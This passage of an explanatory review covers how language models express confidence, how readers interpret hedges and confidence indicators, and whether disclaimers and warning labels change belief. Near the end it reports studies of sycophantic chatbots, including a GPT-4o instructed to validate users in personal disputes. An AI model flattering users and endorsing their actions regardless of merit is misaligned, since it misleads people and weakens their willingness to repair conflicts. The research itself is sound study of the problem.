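Researchers who can see the probabilities a model gives to each piece of text can calculate how likely it was to write a particular answer. This measures confidence in the wording more than in the claim. If a model gives 30% each to "six", "six tablets" and "no more than six", each version looks doubtful, even though the model would give the same dose 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by adding "True/false:" after the answer and measuring the probability that the next word would be "True".

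Researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers give a limit of six tablets, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This measures how stable an answer is, but a model that has picked up a common mistake may repeat it every time. Asking 20 times also takes 20 times as much computation as asking once.

### Early results

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 additions and subtractions. Each example included GPT-3's own answer, right or wrong, and a confidence level equal to its accuracy on that type of sum. When they tested it on other questions that had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence was off by an average of 16 points. The probability it gave to the wording of its answer was off by 34 points, and the probability it gave to the answer being true was off by 38. On multiplication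 and division, stated confidence was off by 19 points and the two probabilities by only 9 and 7.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023; a different Xiong from the privacy experiments) asked five models to state their confidence as a percentage, without first training them to do so. Most of the answers were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, but its expected calibration error averaged 0.18 over eight datasets, and its AUC was 0.63, not far above chance.

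When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but identical confidence scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Repeated sampling distinguished them better. With GPT-3.5, measuring agreement among five answers raised the average AUC from 0.56 to 0.73, though the AUC was only 0.66 on professional law questions.

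### Whether hedges match internal confidence

Repeated sampling also makes it possible to check whether a hedge reflects any instability in the model's answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call this match faithfulness:

faithfulness = 1 − (1 ÷ n) × Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here n is the number of claims in the answer. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give that a claim is true, judging only from the answer. Confidence is the share of 20 repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. Yona and colleagues had another model, Gemini Ultra, make both judgments, and found that its scores agreed well with human ones.

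Suppose a chatbot answers, "The limit is probably six tablets. It is lower for people with kidney problems."

| Claim | Decisiveness | Repeated answers that contradict it | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is six | 0.70 | 8 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| It is lower with kidney problems | 1.00 | 6 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The average gap is 0.20, so the faithfulness is 0.80. Most of the loss comes from the sentence without a hedge.

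Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. They weighted every level of confidence equally when averaging the scores, so a model that always sounds certain would score 0.5. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the scores a little, to 0.70 at best, but the models still hedged some stable answers and stated some unstable ones flatly.

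This measure depends on how people read hedges, but a model could use hedges consistently in its own way. It might write "perhaps" only when its confidence is high, and a reader who had learned this could still infer its confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, again by repeated sampling.

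When they used these averages to predict confidence on new questions, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on the same dataset and between 0.12 and 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same phrase could go with quite different levels of confidence in different tasks.

Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedged was therefore more informative than which hedge it chose. A tester who asks whether readers can tell "possibly" from "probably" may be testing a distinction that the model doesn't reliably make.

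### Training models to report their confidence

Training can improve faithfulness a lot. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train small open models to write a confidence number after each sentence. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Here the program gave higher scores to answers whose confidence numbers matched the results of repeated sampling, and it also rewarded accuracy and calibration.

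The "metacognitive" feedback came from a further task in which the model predicted how faithful its own numbers were. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, those with more accurate predictions counted more in training.

| Faithfulness, averaged over ten datasets | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

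GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, although the researchers could only prompt those models, not train them. The method used 2,000 trivia questions for training, and the gains carried over to mathematics and other subjects. (The scores come from a revised version of Yona and colleagues' average, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

Another model then turned the numbers into hedges, with almost no loss of faithfulness. Human raters strongly preferred these hedges to those from a rival method. But they judged qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, so their ratings don't show what readers take the hedges to mean.

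### Faithful but wrong, calibrated but unfaithful

A faithful model reports its internal confidence accurately, but its internal confidence can be wrong. Here are two invented chatbots that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% for every answer | 60% for every answer |
| Confidence from repeated sampling | 100% for every answer | 100% for 50 answers, 20% for the other 50 |
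| Right answers | 60 of 100 | all 50 of the stable ones, 10 of the unstable ones |
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.4 | 0 |

Chatbot A faithfully reports its internal confidence, but that confidence is miscalibrated, so making its wording more faithful wouldn't help. Chatbot B's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but leaves out useful information. If it reported 100% and 20% instead, it would be both faithful and calibrated, and readers would know which half of its answers to check.

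A more faithful model can be less well calibrated. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, metacognitive feedback made Llama more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but the Brier score for its internal confidence was worse (0.26 compared with 0.20, where lower is better). Lin and colleagues point out that a model could also be calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person, without reporting anything about its own state.

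Only calibration belongs in the accuracy key. If six tablets is the wrong limit, getting the same answer from the chatbot 20 times in a row wouldn't help the woman with the bad back. Faithfulness is more useful to developers, who need to know whether to fix the wording or the confidence behind it.

### Calibration in recent models

How well recent models are calibrated depends heavily on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports on models that judged whether portraits were real. Sánchez (2026) gave models several tasks, including a quiz on reading charts, in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chances of settling open mathematical conjectures and then attempt them, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*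 The table shows average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-generated portraits | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| Reading charts | +0.8 | −7.8 |
| Settling open conjectures | +51 (Sol Ultra version) | not tested |

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of solving each conjecture at 62% on average, but it solved only nine of the 87, or 10%. An estimate of 50% for every conjecture would have had a better Brier score. Its estimates still helped to rank the conjectures, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70.

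How questions are chosen explains some of these differences. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked the conjectures itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours problems it had overrated. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) admitted only questions that several leading models had got wrong. In August 2025 the calibration errors on its leaderboard ranged from 34 to 89 points. Such figures are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong about everyday matters, so an accuracy key should use the kinds of question users ask.

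Sometimes a model's stated confidence doesn't help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models judged the age of a text's author. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Sol looked for false statements in AI-written text, it gave the highest level of confidence more often than any other level, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

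A tester also can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% would have earned a Brier score of about 0.19 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models did worse than random guesses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.37, behind Google's older 2.5 models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on a test with images, and even Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10 points.

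Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the answer key, which can mark a confident correct answer as wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a question about the tennis player Jimmy Connors for which the official answer was ten Grand Slam titles. The model correctly answered eight and was marked wrong. Correcting this and similar errors raised one model's measured accuracy by four points and another's by three.

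### Whether chatbots should hedge like people

Ulmer and colleagues argue that chatbots should follow human conventions to some degree. People already interpret hedges without training, and hedges fit naturally into a conversation. They also cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in hedged statements held up better.

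The objection is that people also use these conventions to be polite and to persuade, so a chatbot that copied them would hedge for reasons unrelated to whether a dose was right. Imitation may already be part of the problem. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models give so many confidence scores between 80% and 100% because they imitate how people write.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a model express uncertainty the way people do without copying how uncertain people are. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse at multiplying three small numbers, so a typical person's doubts would have been wrong for it. A developer could therefore base the meaning of "probably" on how people understand it and use the model's own record to decide which answers should include it. This works less well for a word like "possible", because readers disagree too much about its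 meaning for it to match any single accuracy rate.

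## What people say they believe after reading a caveat

A reader can understand the "probably" in an answer and still believe the answer as firmly as before. To find out whether a caveat changed her belief, a researcher has to ask her. The woman with the bad back could explain in an interview how she interpreted the chatbot's "I'm not certain", rate the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, or estimate the chance that six tablets is right. An interview can uncover a misreading that nobody expected. Ratings from thousands of people can show whether a caveat lowers belief on average. A probability estimate is the most informative, because a researcher can compare it with how often such answers are right and see whether her belief fell to the right level.

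### What people think "confidence" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, began by interviewing eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. In each hour-long interview, they showed the person mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects. One reply was shown with high confidence and another with low confidence, using several designs, including percentages ("85%" and "30%").

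All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between interpretations during their own interviews.

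These readings lead to different decisions. Suppose an answer lists ten side effects and is marked 85%. Someone who thinks 85% of the answer is accurate will expect one or two of the ten to be wrong. Someone who takes 85% as the chance that the whole answer is right will think the list is probably correct. Someone who thinks the system has already checked the list may not check it.

Eight interviews are likely to reveal the common readings, but they can't show how common each one is. If a fifth of users share a misreading, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight randomly chosen users will have it (1 − 0.8⁸). If only one user in twenty has it, the chance falls to 34%. A tester could use interviews to collect wrong answers for a comprehension question, then put that question to a larger and more varied sample. Warren and colleagues interviewed only people under 30, so they may have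 missed misreadings that are more common among older people.

### Small changes in a large experiment

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. About 96% said they checked answers at least some of the time. That figure may be too high, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they used sources about twice as often as they clicked on them.

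The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer, for instance, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. About 4,100 people saw high or low confidence, shown as a label, a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The rest saw only source icons or no indicator. Everyone rated the answer from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate").

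The average rating was 3.77 among people who saw high confidence and 3.62 among those who saw low confidence. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.09 to 0.21 points, which rules out a much bigger effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw high confidence would give the higher rating only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so people were not very good at spotting errors themselves either.

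Warren and colleagues also compared the types of indicator with one another. This is a weaker test of comprehension, because the average for each type combines people who saw high confidence with people who saw low confidence. These invented ratings show how that can mislead:

| What readers think the indicator shows | No indicator | High confidence | Low confidence | High and low combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
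| How likely the answer is to be right | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| That the chatbot is a good one, whatever the level | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Readers who understand the indicator change their ratings by a full point between its low and high levels, but their combined average is the same as with no indicator, so the indicator looks useless. Readers who misunderstand it give the same rating at both levels, but their average is higher, so the indicator looks effective. In the real experiment, answers with only source icons averaged 3.79 and answers with percentages averaged 3.66, and no two types of answer differed significantly.

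The contrast between high and low confidence is still an incomplete test of understanding. Someone who thinks 85% is the share of the answer taken from a source will also rate that answer above one marked 30%. The experiment didn't measure how people interpreted the indicator, so the small effect could come from people who didn't notice the indicator, misread it or didn't believe it. It is also unclear how much ratings should rise, on a scale from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate", when the stated confidence goes from 30% to 85%.

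Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical answers. Their accuracy ratings don't clearly support this, since the effect of high versus low confidence didn't differ significantly between topics.

Finally, participants learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again on a five-point scale. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. Overall, it fell by 0.57 among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The researchers conclude that it may be safer for an indicator to understate confidence than to overstate it. Part of the difference may be because people who saw high confidence started with more trust to lose.

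### Asking people what influenced them

Asking people how much a caveat influenced them can go wrong, as *The Transparency Trap*, a small exploratory study, shows. Its 52 participants each read about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI. Some texts had a disclaimer at the top or the end, and others had none. After every text, including those without a disclaimer, participants rated how much "the disclaimer" had influenced their opinion, from 1 ("no influence at all") to 5 ("very strong influence").

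The average rating was 3.12 without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 with one, depending on its position and type. The right answer for a text without a disclaimer is 1, so people who gave higher ratings to such a text were plainly not reporting the influence of anything in it. They may have been thinking of a disclaimer on an earlier text, or chosen the middle of the scale because the question implied that they had seen one.

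Texts without a disclaimer got an influence rating of 3.12, so the disclaimer accounts for at most 0.28 points of the 3.40 rating, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Without that comparison, 3.40 would have looked like moderate influence. The study also suggests that people ignore banners above AI texts, because they rated the influence of these banners at only 3.11. But that rating is 0.01 below the one for no disclaimer and comes from roughly 40 responses.

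A researcher can avoid the problem by asking people what they believe about the answer with and without the caveat, then using the difference to work out the caveat's influence.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies may hesitate to show uncertainty because they fear that users will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested a similar fear about official statistics. In one text, a report put the number of unemployed people in the UK at 1,484,000. Some participants read only that figure. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number could be "somewhat higher or lower".

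The researchers asked separately about trust in the number and trust in the people who produced it. A tester should do the same for a chatbot, because a caveat on a doubtful answer ought to lower trust in that answer but not necessarily in the chatbot as a whole. The table shows the combined effects from the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with showing no uncertainty.

| | Range | Sentence |
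|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust in the number only slightly and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced both more, possibly because people who read only the sentence imagined a larger error than the range would have shown.

The second experiment casts doubt on that explanation. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Neither change detectably affected how uncertain the number seemed. People noticed some uncertainty but apparently took in little about how much, which is a serious problem for a chatbot that displays different levels of confidence. The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range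 was wide without more context, though they admit that this doesn't explain the result for the words.

They also ran an experiment on the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, visitors to an article about the job market saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers in the final sample, the range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (3.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.31 for the bare figure). It had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" alone had no detectable effect on any measure, as in an earlier online experiment. A one-word hedge in a chatbot's answer may be as easy to overlook. The readers were volunteers, about three quarters of them men and about three quarters with degrees, so other people might react differently.

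In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. All 10,519 participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence instead lowered it by 0.26 points.

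In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range had no detectable effect on trust, but it didn't make the numbers seem more uncertain either. One group read that daily deaths in the coming week would average about 591 and rated the uncertainty of that figure at 3.99 out of 7. Another group also read that the figure could be anywhere from 371 to 1,081 and rated it at 3.94. Trust may have held up only because people didn't register the uncertainty that the range conveyed. Researchers who measured trust alone would have concluded that the range worked, so anyone testing a caveat's effect on trust should also check that people noticed the uncertainty.

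Neither team found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, so the participants in *The Transparency Trap* who took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty may be a minority. However, people may also judge a chatbot differently from a statistics office.

### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants for probabilities instead of ratings. In their two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each judged 40 answers from a language model. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. Participants saw each answer with an explanation, but not the model's confidence.

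The first 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The other 179 read explanations in which the model, as instructed, said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The table compares the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) and discrimination (AUC) with those of the models' internal confidence. The rows for matched wording include only cases where the wording fit the model's confidence, such as "not sure" for an answer the model gave a low probability.

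| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

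Readers given the default explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, so the explanations left out useful information. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at judging the answers.

Longer explanations made readers more confident in the models' answers without helping them judge those answers. The researchers had the models write long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5), short ones (34 words), and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers' average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

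Matched wording closed about 70% of the calibration gap between readers and model for GPT-3.5, and about half of it for PaLM 2. Readers of the small GPT-4o ended up better calibrated than the model. Matched wording also closed 35% to 65% of the discrimination gap, depending on the model.

These gains come from a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Participants saw "I am sure" on low-confidence answers as well as high-confidence ones, and the researchers later discarded every judgment where the wording didn't match. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.69 and the ECE was 0.20 instead of 0.15, which is still better than with default explanations. The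 simulation could also underestimate the benefit, because people who used a consistently matched system for weeks might learn to take its hedges seriously, and these participants had no chance to.

The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the argument as well as the tone. When GPT-3.5 had to explain briefly why it was "not sure" of a correct answer about two colliding carts, it ended by recommending a wrong one. Readers may have doubted such answers because of the argument rather than the hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less confident. The AUCs were similar, at 0.68 and 0.69, so changes in the argument probably don't explain most of the gain.

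All three models are now old, and newer ones may sound more or less certain by default, which would change the size of both gaps. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the stated confidence of more recent models but did not ask readers to judge the answers.

The benefit a perfect reader could get from a model's confidence may have changed less. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers and reports an average AUC of about 0.71. At that level, a developer who withheld doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold about half of the correct answers. A reader who understood every hedge perfectly and rejected doubtful answers would face the same trade-off.

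### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

If readers' probabilities can reveal a bad caveat, developers can also use them to train a model to write better ones. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model "linguistically calibrated" if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The definition covers whole paragraphs, which may contain many claims with different levels of doubt.

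The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. First, they had it write several paragraphs on the same topic, and another model merged these into one. If nine of ten paragraphs named the same band, for example, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence in that name. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs directly.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a program standing in for a reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a trivia question. Llama's reward depended on the probability the program gave to the right answer:

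reward = log(probability given to the right answer)

This is another proper scoring rule. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one Llama favors is right 60% of the time. If its paragraph leads the reader to assign that answer a probability of 60%, the average reward is −0.67. If the paragraph sounds so certain that the reader assigns it 95%, the average falls to −1.23, because the reward is very low when the answer is wrong. Llama therefore earns the highest average reward when it conveys as much doubt as its record justifies.

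Band and colleagues then tested the paragraphs on human readers, along with those from a version of Llama trained only to be accurate:

| Training | Readers' answers that were right | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 60% | 0.40 |
| First stage | 57% | 0.16 |
| Both stages | 60% | 0.12 |

The error of 0.40 is what readers would get if they rated every answer 100% likely to be correct and 40% of the answers were wrong. Readers may have seemed this trusting because the researchers had told them to ignore their own knowledge and go by the paragraph. Without that instruction, readers of default explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had errors of 0.17 to 0.29, so the training would probably help ordinary users less than the table suggests.

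Many of the confidence statements were also plain percentages, as Band and colleagues acknowledge, and a reader can copy a percentage into a forecast without thinking about what it means. The calibration also carried over only partly to other subjects. On biomedical questions, with a language model as the reader, the calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.11 on trivia. That is better than 0.62 for the version trained only for accuracy, but someone asking about a medicine could still end up far too confident.

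Later work has relied even more on language models in place of human readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses one model to rewrite answers and three others to rate how confident the answers sound, after checking those three against Tao and colleagues' human ratings. This is cheap, but it tunes the wording to a typical reader, and people differ widely in how they read phrases such as "fairly sure".

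## Experiments with general disclaimers and descriptions of weaknesses

A developer can word a single answer to match its chance of being right, but a general disclaimer or a list of known weaknesses covers the whole system, so readers have to work out how it applies to each answer. The oldest evidence on whether such statements work comes from product warnings.

### What product warnings achieve

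*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) combined 15 studies covering 79 experimental conditions. It found that warnings increased safe behaviour among both students and other people, as Andrews (2011) explains in *Warnings and Disclosures*. Compliance varied a lot, though, and in a few studies the warnings backfired.

In 2004 Argo and Main published separate meta-analyses of how warnings affect attention, comprehension, judgment and compliance. People paid more attention to warnings that were vivid or printed on the product itself, and to warnings about unfamiliar products. But none of the features they examined detectably affected comprehension. If the same is true of chatbots, making a disclaimer more vivid will get more people to notice it but won't help them understand it.

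A larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), drew on 243 effect sizes from 66 articles. It gives the effect at each stage as a correlation, where 0 means no effect:

| Stage | Labels urging people to cut down or stop | Labels about safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
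| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Suppose half the participants in a study see a label, and half of all participants behave safely. A correlation of 0.18 means 59% of people with the label behave safely, compared with 41% of those without it. With a correlation of 0.39, the figures are about 70% and 30%.

A chatbot's disclaimer is more like a label about safe use, since it asks people to check answers rather than stop using the chatbot. The 0.39 is therefore encouraging, but it measures compliance, which isn't always the right response to a chatbot. The results for different stages may also come from different studies, so the table doesn't follow one group of people from attention to behaviour.

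### When a warning leaves people worse off

A person who gives advice can respond to a warning about it, unlike a product with a warning label. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested what happens when advisers have to disclose a conflict of interest. Cain gives the full figures in a thesis with the same title.

The 147 participants, all students, played a game with six jars of coins. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. "Advisers" could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high, and in half of those cases the estimator saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the suggestion.

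| Average over the six jars (true value $18.16) | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure apparently made estimators more sceptical. The gap between advisers' suggestions and estimators' guesses was about $2.50 wider than when the conflict was hidden, though not significantly so. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4, which more than cancelled this out. They may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount the advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead people who had been warned. Estimators made larger errors and earned less, though the drop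 in pay narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, at $18.14, but the individual guesses were widely scattered.

Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes made their estimates more accurate. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which 261 people estimated house prices, which people judged more accurately. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they shared the estimators' interests, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

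Much of this harm wouldn't carry over to chatbots, because a language model doesn't inflate its answers in response to a banner its developer has put above them. But people could still fail to discount a chatbot's advice enough. Cain and Moore studied that problem separately in an unpublished experiment with no adviser present. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, some that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low, and some that it was random. The rest got a vague warning that its source might have wanted to push them one way or the other.

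The suggestions pulled answers strongly towards them, and which warning people had read made no detectable difference. Knowing the direction of the bias apparently didn't help people correct for it. But with only about 28 students per warning, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Every group also received a warning, so the experiment can't show whether all four warnings helped or none did.

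In another experiment, described by Loewenstein and colleagues, people chose between two prize draws, one much better than the other, on the advice of someone who would gain if they picked the worse one. Among those who received bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser did not disclose this conflict of interest and 81% when the adviser did, even though people trusted the advice less after the disclosure. They followed it partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation, and they were much less likely to do so when the disclosure came from an outside source.

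Few people worry about offending a chatbot, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about AI. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat a fall in trust as proof that a caveat has worked.

### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

Trust and behaviour also diverged, though less dramatically, in the largest of these experiments on AI. It concerned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

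Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a banner could prevent this. They analysed responses from 2,610 people who had been in a dispute, for example over excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each person discussed the dispute in an eight-turn live chat with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

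They randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the chat window:

- no banner
- a notice that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning about flattery: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being

The banner stayed on the screen throughout the chat. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot, how much they had been in the right, and whether they should apologize, make amends or change something about themselves.

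The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure. Both flattery warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Trust in its morals fell by 0.18 standard deviations (Cohen's d) with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Trust in its performance fell by 0.11 with either warning, as did its perceived objectivity, and people were less likely to say they would use it again. These changes are small. With a drop of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning has about a 55% chance of trusting the chatbot's morals less than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner.

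Neither warning detectably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic AI without reducing its influence.

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The researchers had prepared for this by choosing 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, before they collected the data. Under their rule, a banner has no meaningful benefit only if the largest benefit in the 95% interval is below 0.15. A benefit here means feeling less in the right or being more willing to make amends. Applying the rule to the published intervals gives a more mixed picture than the paper's title:

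| Outcome and banner | Effect (95% interval) | Largest benefit in the interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeling in the right** | | | |
| AI notice | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | 0.15 | borderline |
| Flattery warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | 0.19 | undecided |
| Flattery and harm | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | 0.20 | undecided |
| **Willingness to repair** | | | |
| AI notice | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | 0.14 | no meaningful benefit |
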